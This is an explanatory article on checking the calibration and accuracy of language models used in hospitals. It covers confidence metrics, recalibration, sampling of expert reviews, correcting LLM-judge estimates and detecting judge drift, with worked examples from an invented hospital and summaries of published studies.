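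On the exam, token probabilities distinguished correct from incorrect answers better than stated confidence did for all nine models. GPT-4o answered correctly 98% of the time when its token probability was above the best cut-off and 66% of the time when it was below. For stated confidence, the figures were 95% and 79%. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports the same advantage outside medicine. But multiple-choice questions suit token probabilities unusually well, because the whole answer is a single letter.

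The ultrasound results are less certain because there were only 94 cases. Agreement between runs clearly beat stated confidence for Gemini 3 Pro, but chance could explain the differences in the other three models. Han and colleagues favour a score that combines agreement with stated confidence. If 12 of 20 runs choose option A with an average stated confidence of 80%, A scores 12 × 80 / 20 = 48. The combined score raised the AUROC to 0.83 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.77 for GPT-5, but for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it did slightly worse than the confidence stated in the first run. In the example, 48 is lower than both the 60% agreement and the 80% stated confidence, so the combined score needs recalibrating before it can be read as a probability.

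### Marking free text right or wrong

A discharge summary can be partly right, so reviewers have to split it into claims, each small enough to be true or false. For example, the sentence "She was treated for pneumonia with five days of amoxicillin and went home without oxygen" contains four claims: the diagnosis, the drug, the length of the course and the lack of oxygen at home. A reviewer checks each claim against the chart. If the drug was actually doxycycline, one of the four claims is wrong.

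Reviewers need rules for splitting a text into claims, or two reviewers will get different counts. Qualifiers should stay attached, because "possible pneumonia" and "pneumonia" are different claims. Vague statements such as "recovering well" also need a rule. For example, reviewers could skip anything they cannot check against a specific entry in the chart.

Each claim in the summary needs a confidence score. The model can output a score for each claim, or the hospital can generate the summary ten times and count how many versions contain the claim. Token probabilities are poorly suited to this because they depend heavily on wording. An LLM judge can do much of the work of splitting summaries into claims and matching claims across versions, but reviewers should check a sample of its output, since its mistakes would otherwise look like the summarizing model's.

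Claim-level scores do not detect omissions. A summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy may contain no false claims, so reviewers also need a list of facts the summary should include. Claim-level accuracy can also be high even when many summaries contain errors. If each of 20 claims in a summary has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the summary has only a 36% chance of being free of errors.

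Grading whole answers is quicker, and Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) did this in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*. They generated 2,000 patient-style questions about 200 radiology reports. Three models answered each question with and without details such as the patient's age, and scored their own confidence from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the 12,000 answers, and on a sample of 1,200 its grades matched the radiologists' final verdict 90.5% of the time.

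| Model | Answers with a serious error | Of these, confidence of 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 113 | 106 (94%) |
| Grok 4 | 7 | 7 (100%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 16 (62%) |

In total, the models gave high confidence to 129 of the 146 serious errors (88%), but this figure alone proves little because they gave high confidence to almost every answer. Comparing high-confidence answers with all answers is more useful. For GPT-4o mini, 16.1% of both groups were inadequate, so a high score was uninformative. For Grok 4, 5.0% of high-confidence answers and 5.1% of all answers were inadequate.

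Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rare low scores were more useful than the paper's conclusion suggests. The published rates imply that about 3% of its answers scored below 8, but those answers contained 10 of its 26 serious errors. A clinic that sent only those answers to a radiologist would have caught more than a third of the serious errors.

### Comparing stated and observed frequencies

A reliability diagram shows how well a model is calibrated. Staff sort the outputs into bins by stated probability, such as 80% to 90%, and plot one point per bin, with the average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A well-calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the stated probabilities are too high.

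One of those points might represent 400 answers that a model gave with 90% confidence. Reviewers find 332 of them correct, or 83%, which is 7 points below the stated confidence. If the true rate were 90%, the share correct in samples of 400 would have a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) = 0.015, or 1.5 points. The gap is 4.7 times that, and chance would produce such a shortfall less than once in 10,000 checks. The model is overconfident when it reports 90% confidence, and its true accuracy on those answers is plausibly between 79% and 86%.

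If there were only 40 answers and 33 were correct, the gap would be about the same size, but chance would produce it about one time in ten. The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent. Four hundred answers about 50 patients provide less information than 400 answers about 400 patients.

The Brier score summarises all the outputs in one number, the average squared distance between each probability and what happened:

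Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the stated probability, and yᵢ is 1 if the event occurred or the answer was correct, and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. The score reflects both calibration and discrimination, so it is a weak test for calibration problems. The 400 answers above have a Brier score of 0.146. If the model had correctly stated 83% each time, the score would have been 0.141, only 0.005 lower, even though the calibration gap is far too large to be due to chance.

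The score also depends on how common the event is. At the invented hospital, even a tool that scored every message at 5% would have a Brier score of 0.0475, which looks excellent. The fair comparison is with a constant guess on the same cases. In the Turkish study, GPT-5.5 Thinking scored between 0.183 and 0.189, while giving every patient the average risk of 30% would have scored 0.210. The model's scores were only 10% to 13% better than that guess, which used no information about individual patients.

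ffrench-Constant and colleagues made such a comparison for 15 models on 200 non-medical questions with four options each. Random guessing with an honest 25% confidence scores 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367, behind Google's older 2.5 models, so a hospital cannot assume that a newer model is better calibrated.

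Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. It is the average gap on the reliability diagram, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |observed frequency in bin b − average stated probability in bin b|

The 400 answers have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.07. The formula uses the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy, so a model that was right 97% of the time at 90% confidence would have the same ECE.

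*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) used expected calibration error (ECE) to compare six models on 2,000 medical exam questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. Each model answered each question, then rated its certainty from 0 to 100 in reply to a second prompt.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
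| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was second in accuracy and fifth in calibration. But these ECEs probably make all six models look less well calibrated than they are. The researchers calculated ECE within each specialty and averaged the results, and with 100 questions even a perfectly calibrated model will show gaps between its confidence and its accuracy by chance. If 100 answers with an accuracy of about 90% fall evenly into three bins, chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.04. The best ECEs in the table are not far above that.

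A model can also get a low ECE by giving every answer a confidence close to its average accuracy. *Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) found this on questions about medical images. With one prompting method, a small Google model called MedGemma had an ECE of 0.05 but an AUROC of only 0.69 for separating right from wrong answers. After the researchers trained it to state better confidences, its ECE worsened to 0.18, but its AUROC improved to 0.93 and its Brier score improved from 0.196 to 0.111. A hospital that uses confidence scores to decide which answers a person checks would be better off with the trained version.

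The two scores can also disagree on current-generation systems. On images of mouth diseases, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* found similar Brier scores for Claude Opus 4.7 (0.104) and Gemini Pro 3 (0.109), but ECEs of 0.251 and 0.083, respectively. Claude's larger calibration error is the easier kind of fault to repair. Shifting its confidences by the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin would have cut its Brier score on those images to about 0.04 or lower.

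None of these medical studies tested newer models such as OpenAI's GPT-6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 or Google's Gemini 4, so a hospital using one of them has to measure the model's calibration locally.

### Calibration intercept and slope

The intercept and slope describe the pattern of the errors, which helps in choosing a correction. They use log odds, written logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, negative below and positive above. Statistical software fits a line relating the stated probability p to the observed probability q:

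logit(q) = α + β × logit(p)

Perfect calibration gives an intercept α of 0 and a slope β of 1. A negative intercept generally means that the probabilities are too high, and a positive one that they are too low. A slope below 1 means that the probabilities are too extreme. *Perioperative risk scores* (Bedford, Redfern and colleagues, 2024) describes such a model, in which patients with a stated risk near 100% might have an observed risk of 75%, while predictions for patients at intermediate risk remain reliable. A slope above 1 means that the probabilities are not extreme enough.

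The same system can be miscalibrated in different ways at different hospitals. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) tested a tool for childhood appendicitis that combines a language model with conventional machine learning. In one group of patients, the calibration intercept was −2.9 and the slope was 1.1, so a stated risk of 50% corresponded to an observed risk of about 5%. In a group from Düsseldorf, the intercept was close to 0 but the slope was 0.51, so a stated risk of 90% corresponded to an observed risk of about 74%, and a stated risk of 10% to about 23%.

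Papers define the intercept in two ways. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026) fits the intercept and slope together, as in the formula above. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) fits the intercept with the slope fixed at 1, so the intercept shows whether the probabilities are too high or too low overall. The difference matters for rare events. Suppose the message assistant has a jointly fitted intercept of 0, which is the ideal value, and a slope of 0.5. A message with a stated 5% chance of being urgent then has a 19% chance. A hospital should report the intercept fitted with the slope fixed at 1, along with the estimated slope.

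### Errors that averages hide

Most of the message assistant's scores are far below the 10% action threshold, so any average mainly reflects those low scores. The 1,700 messages it does not flag in a month might be distributed as follows.

| Stated probability | Messages | Urgent messages expected | Urgent messages found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 1,650 | 6.6 | 2 |
| 7% | 50 | 3.5 | 8 |
| Both groups in one bin | 1,700 | 10.1 | 10 |

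A single bin for all predictions below 10% makes calibration look almost perfect, even though 16% of the 50 messages just under that threshold are urgent and the hospital wanted a nurse to see anything above 10%. Giving those 50 messages their own bin would barely change the ECE, because a 9-point gap in 50 of 2,000 messages adds only 0.002. The hospital needs to check the bins on either side of the threshold separately. It also needs more than one month of data, because even with a well-calibrated model, eight or more messages in that group would be urgent by chance about one month in 45.

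Calibration usually matters most for high-confidence answers, because staff are least likely to check them. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), which is not about medicine, found an average calibration error of 0.12 for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1. Among the answers with the highest confidence, GPT-5.2's error was 0.008 and Gemini 3.1's was 0.12.

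A single subgroup can account for the whole gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Suppose that 320 of the model's 400 answers with 90% confidence were about messages in English and 80 were about messages in Spanish. If 288 of the English answers and 44 of the Spanish ones were correct, overall accuracy would be 83% (332 of 400). Accuracy would be 90% in English, matching the model's confidence, but only 55% in Spanish. Lowering every confidence to 83% would make the model underconfident in English and leave it badly overconfident in Spanish.

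Boie and colleagues found that calibration differed widely between specialties. Averaged over the six models, ECE ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. Chance could account for most of the error on skin questions, but not for most of the error in social and preventive medicine. The researchers did not control for how hard the questions were, so the specialty itself may not be the cause of the differences.

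### Earlier answers in the prompt

Calibration can also depend on whether the model sees its own previous estimates. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, October 2026) used the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom later needed a breathing machine. At several points in each stay, a model estimated the chance that the patient would need one within 24 hours, once from the current data alone and once with its previous assessment in the prompt.

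In the most detailed tests, on the open model Qwen3-8B, adding the previous assessment moved the estimate further from the outcome in 46% of cases and closer in 30%. The average error grew by 3.6 percentage points. It also grew in the seven other open models tested, by at least 0.4 points. Part of the increase in error may come from a general upward shift, because the estimates rose by 9.5 points on average and at least half were for patients who never needed the machine.

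Zeng and Zhang provide stronger evidence from a controlled version of the experiment, in which they kept the current data fixed and changed only the previous estimate in the prompt. Raising that estimate from 10% to 90% raised the model's new estimate by 26 percentage points. Telling the model to consider the current evidence first did not measurably reduce its errors, and warning it that the earlier assessment might be outdated made them slightly larger.

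These are small models, and Qwen3-8B performed poorly on the task to begin with. Its AUROC was about 0.54, and its Brier score of 0.281 was worse than the 0.25 it would have received for always predicting 50%. A model that predicts this poorly from the current data may rely more on an earlier number than a stronger model would. The risk is still easy to test for. If a patient writes to the invented hospital in the morning and again in the evening, the assistant can score the evening message with and without the morning's score in the prompt, and reviewers can compare both results with the labels.

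### Correcting the probabilities

Recalibration corrects a model's confidence scores without changing the model. The hospital fits the correction on labelled cases and should then test it on different cases, because a correction tends to look better on the cases used to fit it.

Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. The model's raw scores for the possible answers, z, normally go through a function called softmax, which turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature scaling divides the scores by a constant τ first:

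corrected probabilities = softmax(z / τ)

This τ is separate from the temperature setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. A τ above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. With two possible answers, a τ of 1.4 turns 90% into 83% and 60% into 57%, and leaves 50% unchanged. Kumaran and colleagues chose τ using 1,000 questions kept out of their main experiments. They note that the correction preserves the ranking of the confidences, which is strictly true only with two options. With four, the order of the options within a question stays the same, but two questions with close confidences can swap ranks.

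Temperature scaling leaves a probability of 50% unchanged, so it cannot correct probabilities that are all too high or all too low. Logistic recalibration, also called Platt scaling, can correct them by fitting the intercept and slope in the formula above and applying them to the model's probabilities. In the winter outbreak that doubled the invented hospital's urgent messages, an intercept of 0.75 and a slope of 1 would change a stated 5% to 10% and a stated 10% to 19%, which are the true risks.

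*A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2026) describes a conventional model that detects a weak heart but overestimated risk. On 4,092 recordings from outside the development data, its average predicted risk was 28.4%, while 8.7% of patients had the condition. The calibration slope was already 1.06, close to the ideal of 1, so only the overall level was wrong. Logistic recalibration lowered the average to 8.6% and the Brier score from 0.121 to 0.061, without changing how the model ranked patients. Language models can have the same fault. In *DIASENTINEL* (2026), a diabetes screening system, the token probabilities implied an average risk of 21.3%, while about 6.0% of patients developed the disease within a year. Logistic recalibration brought the two figures much closer.

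Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher stated probability should never mean a lower observed one. It sorts the cases by stated probability and merges neighbouring groups that break this rule. Suppose a model is right 62% of the time at a stated 60%, 58% at 70%, and 75% at 80%, with 100 answers in each group. The first two groups are out of order, so both get their combined rate of 60%, and the third gets 75%. The method can fit almost any curve that never falls, but it needs more data than fitting a straight line, and it gives the same value to merged cases that the model had ranked differently.

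The best recalibration method depends on the data. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* (Bigan and Dufour, 2026) used token probabilities from GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B to predict death from sepsis, the spread of stomach cancer and a type of leukaemia. The raw probabilities bunched near 0 and 1. Logistic recalibration improved the Brier score but squeezed the probabilities into a narrow range. In the two cancer datasets, this made decisions at realistic action thresholds worse than with no correction. Isotonic regression and beta calibration did better. The researchers preferred beta calibration, a more flexible relative of the logistic method, because it avoids ties. They fitted these corrections on only 10 to 50 patients, so logistic recalibration might do better with several hundred.

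Each of these corrections is valid only for the model version that produced the data. Suppose the hospital corrects its old model's 90% to 83%, then switches to a model that is right 90% of the time when its stated confidence is 90%. The old correction would make the new model underconfident by 7 points. *TCMQA* (2026) shows how much the confidence scale can change within one family of models. It measured confidence by the margin in token probability between possible answers, and accuracy rose with the margin in every model. But Qwen2.5's margins reached about 20, while Qwen3.5's stayed within a much narrower range, so a margin of 3 meant a different chance of being right for each model.

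Changing the prompt can also shift the confidence scores, as can switching from stated confidence to token probabilities. The hospital should therefore fit a new correction after any of these changes. For a candidate version, it can fit the correction on some of the labelled cases from the silent run and check it on the rest before nurses see any of the new scores.

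## Obtaining enough expert labels for repeated checks

Every check on the live model needs fresh reference labels, and experts are slow to produce them. If two nurses each take two minutes to judge a message, labelling the invented hospital's 2,000 monthly messages takes 133 hours, most of a month's work for one full-time nurse. Summaries take longer because the reviewer also has to read the chart. Asking clinicians to label outputs while they work is also difficult. In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) note that radiologists often resist requests to verify AI results in real time.

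Some labels also arrive late. If a model predicts readmission within 30 days, the hospital cannot have a full set of labels for March discharges until 30 April. Ten days after discharge, a patient who has come back is a confirmed positive, but nobody is yet a confirmed negative. If the hospital counts everyone still at home as a negative, the model will seem to overestimate the risk. The hospital should therefore include only patients whose 30 days are over, even though waiting may leave a fault unnoticed for two months.

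### How far experts agree

Expert labels contain mistakes too. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) had ten physicians mark answers from five language models as correct or incorrect. On average, two physicians agreed 84% of the time. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and where 1 is perfect, was 0.61.

If each physician makes mistakes independently and at the same rate, 84% agreement implies that each is wrong about 9% of the time. A model that was right 98% of the time would score about 90% when graded by one physician. A majority vote of three physicians would be wrong about 2% of the time, and the model would score 96% under that vote.

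Voting helps much less when experts disagree about the rules. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), two oncologists labelled 50 cases from a safety test of language models that advise on cancer treatment. One matched the test's reference labels in all 50 cases and the other in 34. Seven of the 16 disagreements were about cases with missing clinical information, where the first oncologist applied the study's definitions strictly. A third oncologist's vote would only have shown which reading had more support. The invented hospital needs written rules for such cases, for example on whether a message about a prescription that runs out tomorrow is urgent.

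### What user feedback measures

Ratings from users cost the hospital almost nothing, but few users leave them. During the pilot in Brussels, physicians rated 47 of 815 answers (5.8%). After the hospital-wide launch, users left 190 ratings in five months, on fewer than 1% of answers. Griot and colleagues suggest that clinicians were busy, weren't required to respond, and had no reason to rate an answer that was merely good enough. Some ratings were also poor guides to accuracy. One physician gave a thumbs-up to an answer but commented that it had misreported an eye operation. When an answer said that palliative care was under consideration, which wasn't in the notes, another physician labelled the statement a hallucination but noted that it was true.

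In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) had more ratings, from an assistant in a US academic hospital's record system. Users rated 1,196 of 74,729 interactions (1.6%). The researchers trained a simple statistical model to predict, before the assistant replied, whether the user would give the answer a thumbs-down. They tested it on 4.5 months of later ratings, retraining it every week. With only the text of the request, the AUROC was 0.618. Adding the user's profession, the department and which language model was answering raised it to 0.719.

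Rejection rates depend partly on who is using the assistant. In cardiology, physicians rejected 9 of the 10 answers they rated, while nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. The department's overall rejection rate was 20%, but it would have been 46% with the same assistant if each group had submitted half the ratings and rejected answers at the same rate as before. Physicians who gave reasons cited inaccuracies and missing detail, so they may have noticed errors that the nurse practitioners overlooked, or they may have asked harder questions. The ratings don't show which. Users may also accept answers with errors they didn't notice, or reject correct answers for being too long.

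Predicted rejection could still help a hospital choose which answers experts read first. At its most cautious setting, the prediction model flagged 25 requests, and users rejected the answers to 22 of them. But users rejected 168 answers in the test period, and the model had to flag 415 of the 427 rated requests to catch 167 of them.

### Choosing which cases to review

Suppose the invented hospital can label 200 messages a month. In a simple random sample, every message has the same one-in-ten chance of selection. In a stratified sample, the hospital divides the messages into groups and decides how many to draw from each, which guarantees that small groups, such as messages in Spanish, appear every month. Risk-weighted sampling also draws more heavily from groups where mistakes are likely or serious.

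The groups in the table are based on the assistant's scores. A stratified sample drawn in proportion to group size would match the fourth column exactly, and a simple random sample would match it on average.

| Group | Messages | Urgent | Proportional sample | Risk-weighted sample | Weight in the risk-weighted sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (10% or more) | 300 | 90 | 30 | 50 | 6 |
| Scored about 7% | 50 | 8 | 5 | 50 | 1 |
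| Scored about 0.4% | 1,650 | 2 | 165 | 100 | 16.5 |

The risk-weighted sample will typically contain 15 urgent messages from the first group, 8 from the second and none from the third. That is 23 of 200, or 11.5%, more than twice the true rate of 5%. To remove the bias, analysts divide each finding by the message's chance of selection:

estimated total = Σ (yᵢ / πᵢ)

Here yᵢ is 1 if the reviewed message was urgent and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the chance that the hospital would select it. A flagged message had a one-in-six chance, so it counts as six. The total is 15 × 6 + 8 × 1 = 98. About one month in eight, the sample will include one of the two urgent messages from the lowest group, which adds 16.5. Over many months, the estimates average 100, the true number.

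A risk-weighted sample always includes at least eight of the ten urgent messages that the assistant failed to flag. A simple random sample includes one on average, and none in about one month in three. The risk-weighted estimate of the number missed also varies less, with a standard error of 5.6 messages instead of 9.5.

The method works only if every message has some chance of being selected. If the hospital stopped reviewing the lowest group to save time, its estimate would stay at eight missed messages even if urgent messages began to score near zero because of a fault.

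Some review schemes give up this property because they aim to correct errors rather than count them. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to decide when patients with a blood cancer had moved on to a new course of treatment. The 9% of treatment changes that involved a transplant accounted for 34% of the model's mistakes. The scheme always sends clinicians the patients whose decisions have the least support from earlier reviews. In simulations based on 136 patients, clinicians had to review 44.6% of patients to reduce the share of the cohort with an uncorrected error to 5%. They had to review 62.2% if they chose patients by the model's stated confidence, and 81.9% if they chose at random.

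That greatly reduces the reviewing needed to correct records. But the scheme gives some patients no chance of review, so weighting cannot recover the error rate among them. Oni and colleagues estimate that rate from past reviews of similar decisions, which could miss a new kind of error. A hospital that uses such a scheme should reserve some of its reviews, perhaps 50 of the 200, for cases drawn at random.

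### What a clean sample proves

If experts review 300 randomly chosen outputs and find no serious errors, the upper limit on the true rate of serious errors is about 1%, with 95% confidence. This limit comes from the rule of three. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random reviews contain no serious errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the largest *p* that keeps this chance at 5% or more is about 3/*n*. If the experts find one serious error among the 300 outputs, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

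A limit of 1% is weak reassurance when errors can kill, because the invented hospital's 2,000 messages a month could still include 20 serious errors. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, experts would need to review about 30,000 messages and find no serious errors. At 300 reviews a month, this would take more than eight years, and the hospital would replace the model long before then. Even if experts read every message, they would need 15 months to reach 30,000. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, a sample of 300 would have only a 3% chance of containing a serious error.

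The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error they see. If they catch only 80%, the upper limit on the error rate after 300 reviews that find no serious errors is 1.25%. For very rare errors, mistaken labels become a bigger problem than sample size. If serious errors occur in 1 in 10,000 cases, a reviewer who wrongly reports one in every 1,000 cases will produce ten false reports for every real one, so a second expert has to confirm each report. Random review can therefore rule out common failures, but evidence about very rare ones has to come from other sources, such as incident reports and tests designed to provoke them.

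### Letting a second model grade everything

A second language model, called an LLM judge, can grade a month of the clinical model's outputs in hours. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that judges often agreed moderately or strongly with experts, but agreement varied considerably by task. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a panel of LLM judges matched the main expert panel more closely than a second human panel did, although the second human panel had scored only 30 cases.

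The share of answers an LLM judge marks correct is a biased estimate of accuracy, even when the judge is good. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Its estimate is too high when the model's true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above 75%. If a new version raised true accuracy from 60% to 90%, the estimate would rise only from 66% to 84%.

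A two-stage design removes the bias. Suppose a hospital produces 2,000 discharge summaries a month and wants to know how many omit an important fact.

1. The judge grades all 2,000 and reports an omission in 500, or 25%.
2. The hospital draws 200 summaries at random, and experts grade them without seeing the judge's verdicts.
3. Analysts compare the two sets of grades on those 200. The judge reported 56 omissions. The experts confirmed 40 of them and found 4 that the judge had missed, making 44. The judge therefore overcounted by 12 in 200, or 6 percentage points.
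4. Subtracting the overcount from the judge's total gives 25% − 6% = 19%, or 380 summaries.

As a formula:

estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ fᵢ + (1/n) × Σ (yⱼ − fⱼ)

The first sum covers all N outputs and the second covers the n that experts reviewed. The judge's grade is f, the expert's is y, and each is 1 for an omission and 0 otherwise. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that this estimator, a form of prediction-powered inference, is unbiased for any sample sizes.

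The experts' reviews alone give a rate of 22%, with a plausible range of 16% to 28%. The combined estimate is 19%, with a range of 15% to 23%. It is lower because, by chance, the judge had flagged a larger share of the random sample (28%) than of all the month's summaries (25%).

A poor judge cannot bias this estimate, but it can make it less precise than one based on the experts' reviews alone. Newer versions of the method therefore give the judge's grades less weight when they predict the experts' grades badly. However, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that the correction can do worse than human labels alone when there are very few labels, and its software reports no judge-based statistics when there are fewer than 15.

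### How many expert reviews are enough

The number of expert reviews needed depends on how well the judge's grades predict the experts'. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) measures this by R², the share of the variation in expert grades that the judge's grades explain. The method first converts each of the judge's verdicts into the expert grade it predicts. In the discharge example, experts confirmed 40 of the 56 omissions the judge reported, so each report counts as 0.71 of an omission. They found omissions in 4 of the 144 summaries the judge passed, so each pass counts as 0.03. R² is about 0.55, and the 200 expert reviews give about as precise an estimate as 400 would without a judge.

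Let n* be the number of expert reviews that would give the desired precision without a judge, and N the number of outputs the judge grades. Rearranging Kim's equation gives the number of expert reviews needed:

n = N × (1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

Kim's main example has a target of 200 reviews and an R² of 0.70. If the judge grades 2,000 outputs, experts need to review only 65. If it grades 400, they need to review about 92. Grading more outputs brings diminishing returns because the number of expert reviews can never fall below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here. With an R² of 0.1, the judge hardly reduces the number of reviews experts need to do.

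The hospital has to estimate R² from a pilot study. Planning with a deliberately low value is safer because an overestimate leaves the hospital with too few reviews. If it planned for 0.70 and the true value was 0.50, its 65 reviews would give the precision of about 126 reviews instead of 200.

Experts should also review more outputs where the judge is unreliable. In another of Kim's examples, the judge grades 500 outputs of each of two types, with an R² of 0.8 for the first and 0.3 for the second. The most efficient plan has experts review 33 outputs of the first type and 61 of the second. A plan that concentrates on the first type needs 195 reviews for the same precision. However, the best plans saved at most 13% compared with sampling both types at the same rate.

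These savings apply to estimates of averages, such as the share of summaries with an omission, but are small when checking for rare, serious errors. If experts review 65 outputs that the judge has passed and find no serious errors, the true rate among passed outputs could still be about 4.5%.

### Errors that judges share

Judges often miss serious clinical errors. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted one clinical error into each of a language model's answers to medical questions. A judge then scored the original and altered answers against a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. On all three sets of questions, the most common result was a tie. In the best set, the original had a 59.9% chance of scoring higher, counting each tie as half a win, compared with 50% for guessing. In one example, an answer with a hundredfold overdose scored about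 the same as the safe original.

The rubrics were the main cause. A criterion such as "recommends pain relief" does not require the judge to check the dose, and nobody can list every possible error in advance. In a test on 380 pairs with tied scores, checking each claim against search results caught about 78% of the inserted errors but also found unsupported claims in 55% of the original answers. Omissions are a separate weakness. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), judges caught most false findings that researchers had added to reports but undercounted missing findings whenever a report lacked more than one.

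Using several models as judges helps less than using independent judges would, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models on a non-medical task and found that together they provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on the same 5.1% of items.

Shared mistakes can also distort the choice between a live model and a candidate version. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models that were less accurate than they were, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. They also underrated more accurate models, because they sometimes marked correct answers wrong. A hospital that keeps an old judge could therefore reject a better candidate. The hospital needs expert labels for both versions, since the judge may err differently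 on each.

### Verdicts that depend on the judge

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested a prompt that tells models to withhold a diagnosis when information is missing. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each answered 300 cases with and without the prompt. According to the main judge, GPT-5.4-nano, the prompt cut the share of unsafe, overconfident answers from 49.3% to 24.7%. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, graded the same answers and found a reduction of only 13.1 points. Among the answers both judges graded, 1,147 were rated unsafe only by GPT-5.4-nano and 15 only by Claude Sonnet 5.

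Physicians then reviewed samples of the answers without seeing either verdict. They agreed with the second judge in all 46 cases that only the first judge had called unsafe. In a further sample, the first judge flagged all six answers that most of the physicians considered unsafe, but also 45% of the safe ones.

Lee and colleagues correct a judge's count using exactly these two error rates:

true rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

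For the ordinary prompt, this gives (0.493 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45), or about 8% unsafe answers instead of 49%. For the cautious prompt, it gives a negative rate, which is impossible. The judge must have flagged a smaller share of safe answers there than in the physicians' sample, which Afrasyab had deliberately filled with difficult cases. The correction works only when the judge's error rates are the same for the outputs being checked, so the hospital should measure them separately for each prompt and model version.

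### When the judge changes

An LLM judge is usually a vendor's model, so it can change without notice. If its scores fall, the assistant may have got worse or the judge may have become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with anchors, a fixed set of outputs that people have already graded and that the current judge keeps regrading. Like the hospital's stored test set, the anchors don't change, so a lasting shift in their grades points to the judge.

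Li tested this on non-medical data by switching the judge from one Gemini model to another partway through a stream of outputs. With 200 anchors, the method detected the change in all 60 simulated runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors, regraded less often, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each. So many anchors were necessary because the new judge's average scores differed from the old one's by at most about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

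A judge can also become less reliable when the cases change, and anchors can miss this. *PromptOps* (2026) counts this loss of reliability as judge drift. For example, a judge that grades ordinary discharge summaries well may misread those from a new transplant unit, while its grades on the old anchors stay the same. Only fresh expert labels would reveal the errors. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a commercial system, also outside medicine, in which people regrade about 300 outputs every week. Several people grade each output, and the judge fails the check if it agrees with the majority much less often than a typical human grader does.

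### A monitoring system for a radiology tool

Flanders and colleagues used language models to monitor a commercial tool that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. The tool analysed 29,766 scans from 14 hospitals between July 2024 and April 2025 and flagged 4.9% of them. Nine language models read the conclusion of each radiologist's report and recorded whether it described a bleed. The majority answer served as the reference label, so no one had to reread the scans to score the tool.

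Two radiologists checked 1,726 of the reports by hand. They found 236 (14%) too ambiguous or incomplete to label, for example because the conclusion said only that nothing had changed. On the remaining 1,490, the best language models had an AUROC of just 0.78. A recurring mistake was counting scalp swelling or bleeding as bleeding inside the skull.

The tool's score depended on which models supplied the labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the tool scored 0.571 against the majority of all nine models and 0.522 against GPT-4o alone. The paper recommends using a group of models over a single one. The tool's closer agreement with the majority labels does not show that those labels are more accurate, though the recommendation may still be good. The radiologists had also seen the tool's output before they wrote their reports, which could have made the tool look better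 than it was.

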